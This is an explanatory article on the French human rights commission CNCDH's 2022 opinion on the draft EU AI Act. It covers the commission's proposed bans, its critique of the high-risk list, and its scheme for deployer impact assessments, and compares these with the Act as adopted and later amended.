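# The CNCDH's 2022 opinion on the draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act

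## The CNCDH, its opinion and the draft law it judged

The Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH) is France's national human rights institution, an independent body that advises the government and parliament. On 7 April 2022 it adopted an opinion, published in English as *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* (2022). Much of the opinion deals with the proposed Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Commission had presented on 21 April 2021. The CNCDH thought the proposal was a good start but too weak. Most of its 19 recommendations concern which uses of AI the law should forbid, what organisations should do before they rely on an AI system, and what people can demand when an algorithm helps make decisions about them.

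The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after three years of negotiation that changed the 2021 draft considerably. Some of the changes matched the CNCDH's recommendations, while others went against them.

### The institution

The CNCDH's recommendations are not binding. The jurist René Cassin, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, prompted its creation in 1947. It holds "A" status at the United Nations, the grade for institutions that fully meet the Paris Principles, the UN's 1993 standards for national human rights bodies. Ministers and members of parliament may ask for its opinion, and it may also take up a subject on its own initiative at any stage of a bill.

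The CNCDH has 64 members in three groups (CNCDH, 2022). Thirty represent non-governmental organisations and trade unions, and thirty are individuals with recognised expertise in human rights. The other four are members because of the office they hold: a senator, a deputy, a delegate of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, and the Defender of Rights, the ombudsman who handles complaints about discrimination and public services.

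The Prime Minister appoints everyone in the two large groups, which is a worry for a body that has to criticise governments, but there are some safeguards. The associations and unions propose their own delegates, and the heads of the Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes oversee the selection, according to the CNCDH's *Appel à candidature* (2026). This was a call for successors to the members whose term ended on 11 November 2026. A law of 5 March 2007 also affirms the CNCDH's independence. However, the CNCDH is not on the statutory list of independent authorities, and *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, a review of the year 2025, counts it among the bodies that define themselves as independent.

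### How the opinion came about

The CNCDH explains in the French original of its opinion, *Avis relatif à l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022), that it took up the question on its own initiative because of the scale of AI's effects on rights. The CNCDH's *Rapport de mandature 2019–2022* describes the usual procedure. A rapporteur leads the work in a sub-committee, which hears outsiders and drafts a text. The full membership then debates, amends and votes on it.

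For the AI opinion the CNCDH heard 36 people. Academics in law and computer science were the largest contingent. The others included:

- the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and the Defender of Rights;
- the CGT, one of the main trade union confederations, through its branch for engineers and managers;
- Numeum, the leading trade association of French digital companies;
- La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association;
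- the UN human rights office;
- the gendarmerie's AI coordinator and the official in charge of France's national AI strategy.

The witnesses represented a fairly broad range of interests, including police and industry as well as their critics. But the list includes nobody from the European Commission, although the opinion faults the Commission for not explaining how it chose which uses to ban. Some witnesses came from bodies with seats on the CNCDH, including the CGT and the Defender of Rights.

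The CNCDH adopted the opinion unanimously, although a majority would have been enough. That means more than it would for a campaign group, because the opinion would put new duties on companies and the membership at the time ranged from Amnesty International and the CGT to MEDEF, the main employers' federation. Unanimity may have required some compromise, though. The opinion's reasoning on AI in the courts is severe, but the recommendation that follows only calls for more reflection.

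*Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022), the CNCDH's press release of the same day, addresses the recommendations to France so that it would push for an ambitious law. The timing was good because France held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, until the end of June 2022. It was also poor, because the three-year term of the CNCDH's members ended that same April and the next membership took office only in November.

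### The draft law

The 2021 draft was an internal-market law, meaning that it set the same rules across the EU so that companies could sell a compliant product in every member state. Its stated aim was to "foster the development, use and uptake of artificial intelligence in the internal market" while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It also applied to companies outside Europe. The European affairs committee of the French Sénat (2023) welcomed that the draft would place obligations on every provider targeting the European market.

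The draft sorted AI by how much harm a use could do, and the rules thinned out as the danger fell.

| Category in the 2021 draft | What it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring by or for public authorities, live biometric identification by police in public spaces | Prohibited, with exceptions for the police |
| High-risk systems | Listed uses in areas such as education, employment, social benefits, policing, justice and migration | Allowed if they met special requirements |
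| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes | People had to learn that they were dealing with AI |
| Everything else | The great majority of AI systems | No new mandatory rules, only encouragement to adopt voluntary codes |

Most of the obligations applied to high-risk systems, and most of those fell on the provider, the body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system under its own authority had much less to do. The 2021 draft and the opinion call this organisation the "user", which is easy to misread as the individual operating the system, while the adopted Act calls it the "deployer".

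Under the 2021 draft, the provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, had to manage risks, check the quality of its data, run a quality management system and keep monitoring the product after the sale. It also had to put the system through a conformity assessment, which an outside body carried out in some cases and the provider itself in others. An employer that bought the software, as deployer, had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and send relevant data back. The draft gave the applicant, whom the CNCDH calls the affected person, no new right to complain or to receive an explanation.

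This division of labour makes sense for a toaster, because the manufacturer knows best whether it is a fire risk. It works less well when the harm depends on who uses a system, on whom and for what. In much of the opinion, the CNCDH tries to move responsibility from the provider towards the deployer and to give the affected person some standing.

### Why the CNCDH wanted more

In the French text, the CNCDH calls the draft a necessary precondition for taking fundamental rights into account. The official English version garbles this sentence, making it sound as if the CNCDH were setting a condition for itself. The CNCDH then finds the draft's guarantees insufficient to ensure respect for those rights in practice. Recommendation 2 asks for stronger provisions in the EU text, to establish a binding legal framework. This wording is a little odd, because an EU regulation is binding anyway, but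 the request makes sense if it means that the duties to protect rights should be as strict as the duties to document a product.

The CNCDH argued that the alternatives to a new law would be inadequate. One alternative was voluntary ethics. Numeum had launched a guide to ethical AI in September 2021, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the subject that November. The CNCDH accepted the principles, which it thought largely coincided with human rights, but objected that they depend on the goodwill of companies and impose no obligations on states. It also noted that firms write such guides because trustworthy products sell better, which suggests that firms will only go so far when protecting rights would hurt sales. This argument rests on incentives, since the CNCDH did not cite a code that had failed. It was still willing to keep soft instruments such as certification and labels,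 which could accompany the law under a regulator's supervision.

The other alternative was to rely on existing law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules against discrimination. The CNCDH saw three gaps in that law. Many AI systems run on data that identify nobody, so data protection law does not cover them. AI can also affect rights other than privacy and equal treatment, and an algorithm can disadvantage groups that discrimination law does not recognise. The opinion borrows an example from the CNIL about dog owners aged 35 to 40 in the Paris region who regularly play sport. If software finds that such people behave alike, an insurer might charge all of them a different price for health cover, and owning a dog is not a protected characteristic.

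The example works better as a criticism of discrimination law than of the GDPR, because once the insurer places a named customer in the group and sets that customer's price, it is processing personal data and the GDPR applies. The broader point still holds, though. Data protection law governs what an organisation does with information about a person, and many of the CNCDH's concerns, such as whether an office should use an algorithm at all, go beyond that.

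In the second half of Recommendation 2, the CNCDH also called for a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more member states. It called this a "Convention 108+ on AI", after Convention 108 of 1981, the first binding international instrument on data protection, which became known as "108+" when states modernised it in 2018. A Council of Europe committee had published possible elements for an AI treaty in December 2021. The opinion does not explain why Europe needed both instruments, but the EU draft started from the internal market, while the committee started from human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The CNCDH largely got what it wanted when the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, which the EU has signed.

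In Recommendation 3, the CNCDH asks lawmakers to take a "human rights-based approach", meaning that people, including the most marginalised, should be able to define their own needs. This is too vague on its own to be the basis for amending the draft law, but the CNCDH is more specific later in the opinion, where it wants deployers to consult the people their systems affect.

In Recommendation 1, the CNCDH asks public institutions to say "algorithmic decision support systems" instead of "artificial intelligence". It objects to that term, and to "neural networks" and "deep learning", because human-sounding words for mathematics encourage either fear or too much trust. The opinion itself still uses "AI" for convenience. The objection is reasonable, but the proposed term is not obviously better. It doesn't suit chatbots or deepfakes, and "support" understates the system's role in fully automated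 decisions, which worry the CNCDH most.

### Other critics, and when they spoke

Other bodies found the draft weak on rights both before and after the CNCDH did. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in June 2021, within two months of the draft's publication. The CNCDH cites that opinion with approval several times. The EDPS issued a further opinion on its own in October 2023. Its French version is titled *Avis 44/2023 sur la proposition de législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) and uses the EDPS's French initials, CEPD.

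Civil society groups published two large joint statements. The first, in November 2021, had 115 signatories, as the civil liberties monitor Statewatch reported in *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. The second had 150, and Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) contains its text. European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, helped draft both.

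The CNCDH's counterparts abroad responded through the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI). In a 2023 common position, ENNHRI welcomed the Act as ambitious but asked for better protection of rights, much as the CNCDH had a year earlier. Late that year, it issued a joint statement with Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, which deal with discrimination (Equinet and ENNHRI, 2023). The two networks made the statement on behalf of more than 60 public authorities in over 40 European states.

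These texts do not all answer the same bill:

| Date | Event | Text under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| 18 June 2021 | Joint opinion of the EDPB and EDPS | The 2021 draft |
| November 2021 | First civil society statement | The 2021 draft |
| 7 April 2022 | CNCDH opinion | The 2021 draft |
| December 2022 | Council agrees its amendments | |
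| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its amendments | |
| 12 July 2023 | Second civil society statement | Parliament's and Council's amendments |
| 23 October 2023 | Second EDPS opinion | The draft in light of later developments |
| 20 November 2023 | Joint statement of Equinet and ENNHRI | Parliament's and Council's amendments |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then Council, approve the Act | |
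| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |

The draft had already begun to change by the time of the CNCDH's opinion in April 2022. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, had proposed a compromise text that dealt with social scoring, biometric identification and high-risk systems, the trade publication ActuIA reported. The CNCDH did not discuss this text and criticised the Commission's original wording. The trilogue, the closed talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, took up the second half of 2023, more than a year after the opinion.

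Ignoring these dates can make positions seem to conflict when they don't. In 2022 the CNCDH criticised the Commission's fixed list of high-risk uses. In November 2023 Equinet and ENNHRI urged negotiators to return to the Commission's approach to that list. By then the alternative under negotiation was an amendment that let providers argue that their systems should not count as high-risk. The CNCDH had never reviewed that amendment.

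During the trilogue, the CNCDH backed the joint statement of 20 November 2023. Together with the Defender of Rights, it highlighted four demands, which *Defenseur des droits et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023) reproduces: wider bans on biometric systems and predictive policing, rights of redress for individuals and groups, Parliament's version of the fundamental rights impact assessment, and independent scrutiny of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The positions on predictive policing and foundation models date from 2023, and the 2022 opinion contains no recommendation on either.

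The critics also overlap. The CNCDH belongs to ENNHRI. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), an old French civil liberties association, held a seat on the CNCDH in the term that adopted the opinion, and it signed the July 2023 statement in Statewatch's *EU: Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*. Amnesty International, which also had a seat, helped to draft that statement. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. They do not always agree, and the LDH was blunter than the CNCDH. In October 2023, the LDH's *La France doit expliquer pourquoi elle veut affaiblir l'encadrement de l'usage* (2023) accused the French government, to which the CNCDH had addressed its recommendations, of trying to weaken the law.

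Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that the Act's obligations take effect in stages. The EU reopened the text before all of them applied. According to the French Sénat, the main purpose of the amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, is to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. The CNCDH has followed that negotiation too, and in April 2026 its *Projet de prohibition des deepfakes sexuels au niveau de l'UE* (2026) supported adding AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes to the list of banned practices.

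## Uses of AI the CNCDH wanted banned

The CNCDH agreed with the Commission that some uses of AI should be banned outright, but thought the draft's bans on manipulation, social scoring and live biometric identification were too narrow or too unclear. It also wanted to ban most emotion recognition, and in its reasoning about AI in court, it came close to calling for a ban there too.

### The three-part test

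When it faulted the Commission for not explaining its choice of bans, the CNCDH pointed to a test from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which France's Constitutional Council and Conseil d'État also apply. An AI system may restrict a freedom only if the restriction is:

- appropriate, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim;
- necessary, meaning that it goes no further than the aim requires and no less intrusive method would do;
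- proportionate, meaning that the burden it creates is not excessive for the result.

For example, facial recognition at a school gate might be an appropriate way to keep strangers out, but it would not be necessary if badges worked just as well.

Courts normally use this test to judge a particular measure, whereas a ban rules out a whole category of uses in advance. Justifying a ban with the test requires arguing that almost nothing in the category would pass, or that case-by-case checks would come too late. The CNCDH argues neither, and it does not take any of its proposed bans through the three steps, which is a bit awkward given its complaint about the Commission.

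The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of banned practices, eventually set out criteria for new bans. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and neither the existing bans nor other EU law may already address it. The Commission had to infer these criteria from the purpose of the AI Act, which has explicit criteria for extending the high-risk list but none for extending the bans.

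### Manipulation

The 2021 draft banned AI systems that use "subliminal" techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both bans applied only if the system distorted people's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

The CNCDH found "subliminal" hard to interpret and thought the ban might cover a lot of ordinary web design, such as cookie banners that offer a single button for accepting everything but make refusal complicated. It was more worried about interfaces that use algorithms to adapt to each user's reactions and exploit that person's weaknesses. Recommendation 4 would ban choice interfaces whose purpose or effect is to manipulate users, to their detriment, by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

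This wording is not much clearer than the Commission's, since "manipulate" and "detriment" are also vague. Without a minimum level of harm, it might make the cookie banner illegal. The recommendation also doesn't mention AI, which most cookie banners don't need. The CNCDH may have been thinking partly of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, since it supported members of the European Parliament who wanted that law to ban manipulative techniques. In *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), the EDPB and EDPS had the opposite worry about the draft, that requirements such as physical or psychological harm would make the bans meaningless in practice.

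The adopted rule is in Article 5 of the AI Act, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows its current wording. Article 5 still covers subliminal techniques and adds deceptive and purposefully manipulative ones. It applies to systems with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, much as the CNCDH wanted, and it protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The harm may now be financial but must be significant, so the rule probably doesn't cover cookie banners. The European Commission concluded in its review that Article 5 already covers the most harmful manipulative interfaces, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act may cover others.

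### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating some of them worse as a result. The draft banned it only when done by public authorities or on their behalf. The CNCDH objected that private companies, such as social networks, also hold enough data to score people. It therefore recommended banning any type of social scoring by anyone (Recommendation 5). It took both this position and the reasoning from the EDPB and EDPS.

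By April 2022 this request was not very controversial. The Council of the EU's compromise text of late 2021 already extended the ban to private actors. The civil society statement of November 2021, which Amnesty International (2021) also published, went further and called for deleting qualifying phrases, such as the condition that scoring take place "over a certain period of time".

The CNCDH did not define social scoring. Banning "any type" of scoring might make it illegal for a bank to rate borrowers on missed repayments, since this also involves judging behaviour and treating some people worse. The CNCDH probably did not intend that.

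Article 5 now applies to private companies too, but it still contains the phrase about a period of time. It bans scoring only when the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A bank can probably still count missed repayments, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing a loan because of an applicant's rude posts on a social network. The condition about disproportionate treatment resembles the CNCDH's own test.

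### Remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their face, gait, voice or similar traits, typically by comparing camera images with a database. The draft banned only its live use by police in public places. Even there, police could still use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for people suspected of any of more than thirty types of offence.

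The CNCDH first objected that the ban left out "post" identification, which works on recordings. It argued that people would be just as reluctant to attend a demonstration if police could identify them afterwards. The opinion cites no evidence for this, but the reasoning is plausible because a marcher cannot know who will search the footage later. The EDPB and EDPS made the same point about political protests. They also thought the line between live and "post" identification was unclear, because it depended on whether there was a "significant delay" and a mass system can identify thousands of people within hours.

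The CNCDH also believed that the draft left police free to use live identification to prevent disorder, because the ban covered only "law enforcement". This looks like a misreading, since the draft defined law enforcement to include preventing crime and threats to public security. The French version's term, *fins répressives*, may have caused the confusion, as French lawyers often contrast *répression* with prevention. The ban did leave a gap for private security firms, which the EDPB and EDPS considered just as threatening to privacy.

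The CNCDH objected most strongly to the exception for suspects, which it thought would weaken the whole ban. Its footnote on the offences mentions fraud, forged administrative documents and stolen vehicles, but not murder, rape or terrorism, which were on the same list. It also doesn't discuss two limits in the draft: the offence had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and police needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases.

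These omissions make the draft look less strict than it was, but the objection still holds. A three-year threshold is low, since fraud carries up to five years in prison in France. Authorisation is a more serious safeguard, but a judge would still have to apply the long list of offences. A camera looking for one suspect also has to examine everyone else who walks past, and the EDPB and EDPS added that there will almost always be enough suspects to justify leaving the system on.

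Recommendation 6 would ban anyone from using remote biometric identification in public places, with a narrow exception. The exception leaves out searches for specific victims, although the CNCDH accepts them in paragraph 24. Read literally, the recommendation would forbid a live search for a missing child unless the child's life were in imminent danger. Both passages also allow identification to protect facilities of vital importance, which the draft Act had not listed. On that point the CNCDH would have allowed the police more than the Commission did, without explaining why.

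Other bodies wanted a stricter rule. The EDPB and EDPS asked for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public places "in any context". Access Now's version of the July 2023 civil society statement, *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, demands a full ban on live and retrospective identification "by all actors, without exception". Equinet and ENNHRI argued that the exceptions under negotiation in late 2023 failed the necessity and proportionality requirements of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, partly because nobody had shown compelling evidence that these systems help keep public order.

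A camera search at a demonstration shows how much these positions differ. Police filming a march might want to find a known fraud suspect in the crowd, either live or by searching the recordings a week later. Or they might have specific information that someone is about to attack the marchers.

| Position | Fraud suspect, live | Fraud suspect, a week later | Imminent attack, live |
|---|---|---|---|
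| 2021 draft | Allowed with authorisation | Allowed as a high-risk use | Allowed with authorisation |
| CNCDH | Banned | Banned | Allowed if strictly necessary |
| EDPB and EDPS | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| July 2023 civil society statement | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| AI Act | Banned | Allowed with authorisation | Allowed with authorisation |

The AI Act bans the live search for the fraud suspect because its shorter list of offences includes murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery but not fraud. It also raises the sentence threshold to four years. Police could still search the march live for an armed robber, which the CNCDH would not have allowed.

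Police may run a live search only if the member state has passed a law permitting it, and only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, register the system. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

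The rules for recordings are much weaker. Under Article 26 of the Act, police need authorisation to search footage for someone they already suspect, no later than 48 hours after starting, but the offence does not have to be on a list of serious crimes. They don't need authorisation for a first attempt to identify an unknown suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, such as footage of a masked man breaking a window. They may not search footage indiscriminately with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, so listing everyone who marched would be illegal.

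These rules apply only from 2 December 2027 under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in service, unless they significantly change the design before then. Until the rules apply, national law and data protection law govern police searches of recordings. This is the CNCDH's clearest defeat on the bans, since it had considered identification from recordings as harmful as live identification.

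### Emotion recognition

The 2021 draft did not ban emotion recognition. Police and migration authorities would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while most other organisations would only have had to tell people they were using it. The CNCDH objected mainly on scientific grounds, quoting a Council of Europe committee that had found no solid evidence that software can read emotions from a face or other biometric data. This argument concerns the "appropriate" part of the test, because a tool that cannot detect emotions cannot serve any aim that depends on detecting them.

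Recommendation 8 would ban emotion recognition unless it aims to strengthen people's independence or, more broadly, their fundamental rights. The CNCDH had in mind learning aids for people with disabilities and companion robots for the elderly. The best defence of this exception is that mistakes matter less when the person can ignore them. Software that misreads job applicants will presumably misread pupils too, but a pupil using a learning aid can often ignore the mistake, unlike a rejected applicant.

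The wording of the exception is a bigger problem. In the paragraph before the recommendation, the CNCDH requires someone to demonstrate that the technology can strengthen independence or rights, but the recommendation itself requires only a good aim. Most vendors could claim one, and a police force might even argue that lie detection protects victims' rights. The EDPB and EDPS were more precise and would have allowed only specified health or research uses.

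Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The CNCDH had first raised emotion recognition in connection with selection processes, and the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. The ban therefore covers the CNCDH's central example, but it is not the general ban the CNCDH wanted. Border guards, shops and police may still use emotion recognition under the rules for high-risk systems.

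In the Commission's 2025 consultation, several respondents asked for a ban in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for one, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. But those rules did not yet apply, so there could hardly have been any evidence of how well they worked.

### AI in court

The CNCDH discussed courts under a heading about the need to extend the ban. Its main example was COMPAS, a program that several US states use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its maker can keep the source code secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant can fully examine how the program reached a score. The CNCDH cited *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, but didn't mention the outcome. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence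 and came with written warnings.

France already forbids this kind of use. Under the first paragraph of Article 47 of the French Data Protection Act, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing of personal data that evaluates aspects of their personality. As the CNCDH notes, this goes further than the GDPR, which restricts only decisions based exclusively on automation. But Article 47 does not forbid other tools, such as software for calculating compensation.

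The French justice ministry's DataJust project was meant to help assess compensation for bodily injury. The ministry abandoned it in January 2022 because there were too many criteria to take into account, and detecting and preventing bias would have taken too many resources. The CNCDH concluded that a compensation tool for judges must not rely on machine learning, because litigants are entitled to an explanation. It also doubted that safeguards could stop overworked judges from almost always adopting the tool's results, and it feared that litigants would question the impartiality of a judge who used such a tool.

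The CNCDH included none of this in Recommendation 7, where it called only for deeper reflection on the benefits and limits of AI in judicial proceedings. It could at least have asked the EU to adopt a rule like Article 47 or to exclude machine learning from compensation tools. A legislator who read only the recommendations would not know that the CNCDH had reached either conclusion.

### Predicting crime and sorting people by their bodies

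The CNCDH said that it had not examined every application in detail, and it left out two uses that other critics wanted to ban.

The EDPB and EDPS wanted to ban police systems that assess an individual's risk of offending or reoffending, because such systems treat people as objects whose behaviour does not depend on their own free will. In March 2022, a month before the CNCDH's opinion, civil society groups made a similar demand in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*. The CNCDH's criticism of COMPAS could have led it to call for the same ban, but it limited itself to the courts.

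Article 5 now bans predictions of whether someone will offend if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. This limit leaves out many systems, probably including COMPAS, which also takes criminal history into account. Equinet and ENNHRI had warned about this kind of limit, arguing that discrimination can persist even when a human checks the prediction. The ban also covers only predictions about people, although the July 2023 statement had called for it to include predictions about places.

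The other use is biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their faces or other physical traits. The EDPB and EDPS, Equinet and ENNHRI, and the civil society coalitions all sought a ban on it. Article 5 forbids using biometric data to infer characteristics such as a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. It does not forbid inferring gender, which the EDPB and EDPS also wanted banned, and it makes an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

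### Changes since adoption

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The rules on enforcing the bans only began to apply on 2 August 2026, so there is still little enforcement to judge them by.

For its 2026 review, the Commission consulted member states, most of which saw no need for new bans. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to its public consultation proposed adding some. The Commission also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents and found a gap that the CNCDH had not considered in 2022. The ban on manipulation did not cover software that produces fake nude images of real people or child sexual abuse material, because such software harms its victims without manipulating them into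 doing anything.

The EU has since banned both, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that companies design to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. People and organisations using a system break the rule only if they set out to make the material. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the new bans as proportionate limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The CNCDH had instead asked whether uses of AI were themselves justified restrictions of people's freedom.

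## The high-risk list and the assessment of effects on rights

The CNCDH did not propose banning most of the AI that worried it. An office that calculates benefits with an algorithm, for example, may seriously damage people's rights or hardly affect them, depending on how it uses the system. The 2021 draft dealt with such systems through a list of high-risk uses. The CNCDH also wanted to require every organisation that uses AI to assess its effect on rights before using it.

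### A list drawn up in advance

The draft classed some AI systems as high-risk because they were safety components of products that EU law already regulated, such as lifts. The CNCDH was more interested in the other high-risk systems, which Annex III of the draft listed under eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, policing, migration, and justice.

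The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III by a delegated act, which changes a detail of a law without the full legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council could object, and the CNCDH noted that the process could take six months. The CNCDH's first criticism was that technology develops faster than this, so the list might miss some dangerous uses.

Six months is not very slow by the standards of EU law. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published in the same month as the opinion, describes a more serious limit. The Commission could add uses only within the eight existing areas. To cover a dangerous use in any other area, the EU would have to amend the Act itself, which can take years. The CNCDH mentioned only that the Commission's power was subject to "certain conditions".

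The CNCDH's second objection was that learning systems can develop in ways their designers did not intend, so some risks appear only later. Its example was a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse soon after its launch in 2016 because of how hostile users interacted with it. This is a good reason to monitor a system after launch, but a weaker one for requiring a study beforehand, since the study might have missed the problem.

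The CNCDH most strongly emphasized its third objection, that deployers had too few duties. The EDPB and EDPS made the related point that providers could not foresee every use. They wanted deployers to carry out the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky processing of personal data.

The CNCDH acknowledged that this existing assessment covers people's rights and freedoms in general, not just their privacy. For a system that processes personal data, a new study would therefore add less than the opinion implies. The main gains would be wider consultation and coverage of systems that use no personal data.

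### What deployers would have to do

In Recommendation 9, the CNCDH asks deployers to assess how their use of an AI system would affect fundamental rights. If they find risks, they must also study how likely and how severe the harm would be. The CNCDH thought this would make organisations take responsibility for choosing AI and start discussing with the people affected whether to use it. The study would also be useful later to those supervising the system and to people trying to understand a decision.

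The recommendation has no exemption for small organisations or for systems outside Annex III. One of the CNCDH's examples is software that detects tax fraud, which the draft's recitals kept out of the high-risk category for policing. A bakery that uses AI to plan its shifts would also have to complete at least the first step.

The assessment would have to contain at least:

- the purpose of using the system;
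- the fundamental rights it is likely to affect;
- a review of whether using it is necessary, appropriate and proportionate, as in the test for bans;
- the arrangements for monitoring it and reducing the risks.

Deployers would also have to justify the settings they choose. To do so, they may need information from the provider, such as details of the training data. The opinion says that the assessment may include this information but doesn't oblige the provider to share it.

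Under Recommendation 10, the risk then determines whom the deployer consults before deciding to use the system. The CNCDH suggested three levels:

| Level of risk | Which systems | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any that affect people's rights | All stakeholders, including staff representatives and associations of service users, consumers and disadvantaged people |
| Moderate | Those with no direct effect on people's rights, such as software for managing leave | Optional, but affected people or their representatives could request it |
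| Low | Not defined | None, but affected people or their representatives could ask for the assessment |

Under Recommendation 11, the level of risk also determines who supervises the system once it is running. If the risk is significant, the deployer, other stakeholders and affected people should regularly test the system and conduct surveys. For a recruitment or management system, staff representatives must be included. If there is no significant risk, the deployer can supervise the system alone.

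The CNCDH particularly wanted supervision to detect discrimination, which is hard for individuals to notice. A rejected job applicant sees only their own result, whereas figures for all applicants may show that the software rejects far more women than men. Software can discriminate even without data on anyone's sex or religion, because other data can serve as a proxy. The CNCDH gives the example of a dietary habit that suggests a person's religion.

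To help people take part in these processes, Recommendations 12 to 14 call for public investment in training, national consultations modelled on France's bioethics forums, and better teaching about AI in schools. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers have a training duty that covers their staff. Since 2026, it has required them only to support their staff's AI literacy, not to guarantee any particular level.

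### Example: a benefits office

France's Defender of Rights had warned in 2017 that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could discriminate in choosing whom to check. Suppose a benefits office wants to buy software that gives each claimant a risk score, so that inspectors know whom to investigate first. Under the CNCDH's scheme, it might proceed as follows:

1. The office states its purpose. It has to decide whether it is looking for deliberate fraud or for any overpayment, because many overpayments are honest mistakes.
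2. It identifies the rights at stake, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to social benefits.
3. It compares the software with random checks and with the inspectors' own judgement. If the software finds hardly any more fraud, the office doesn't need it. If it finds more, but only by subjecting thousands of innocent single parents to intrusive checks, it may be disproportionate.
4. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. If the software learned from past investigations that concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, it will probably do the same. An unnecessary letter does little harm, but a suspended payment may leave a family unable to pay the rent.
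5. Since the software affects people's rights, the office grades the risk as high and consults staff representatives and claimants' associations. They might point out that people with irregular working hours often report their income late, which can look like fraud.
6. The office decides whether to go ahead. If it does, it might remove some of the data or forbid staff to suspend payments because of a score alone.
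7. Once the software is running, the office, its staff and claimants regularly check how often it flags innocent people in different groups.

The answer in step 6 can be that the system should not be used. ENNHRI's *10 key recommendations for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) cites an assessment in Rotterdam which concluded that a fraud-detection system should not go into use, because of doubts that it could be transparent and lawful enough.

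### Deployers grade their own risk

The same office could reach a much more convenient result by arguing that the software only suggests which files to open, that an inspector makes every decision, and that the software therefore has no direct effect on anyone's rights. The risk would then be moderate and consultation would be optional. Claimants could request it, but only if they knew about the software. The office could also argue that it may supervise the system alone.

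Claimants' associations would be the most likely to dispute this grade, but they join the process only after the office has set it. The opinion does not assign any outside body to check the grade. Deployers have a reason to choose a lower one, since consultation takes time and may produce embarrassing objections.

Even honest deployers may find the grading difficult. Paid annual leave is a right under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so software that wrongly refuses leave would affect that right quite directly. Yet the CNCDH says that leave-management software does not directly affect people's rights.

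Many organisations may also lack the necessary skills. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts about high-risk AI in five areas, including public benefits, and found that many people in the field do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. ENNHRI therefore wants the people who carry out assessments to have expertise in fundamental rights, and worries that organisations will leave the job to their data protection officers.

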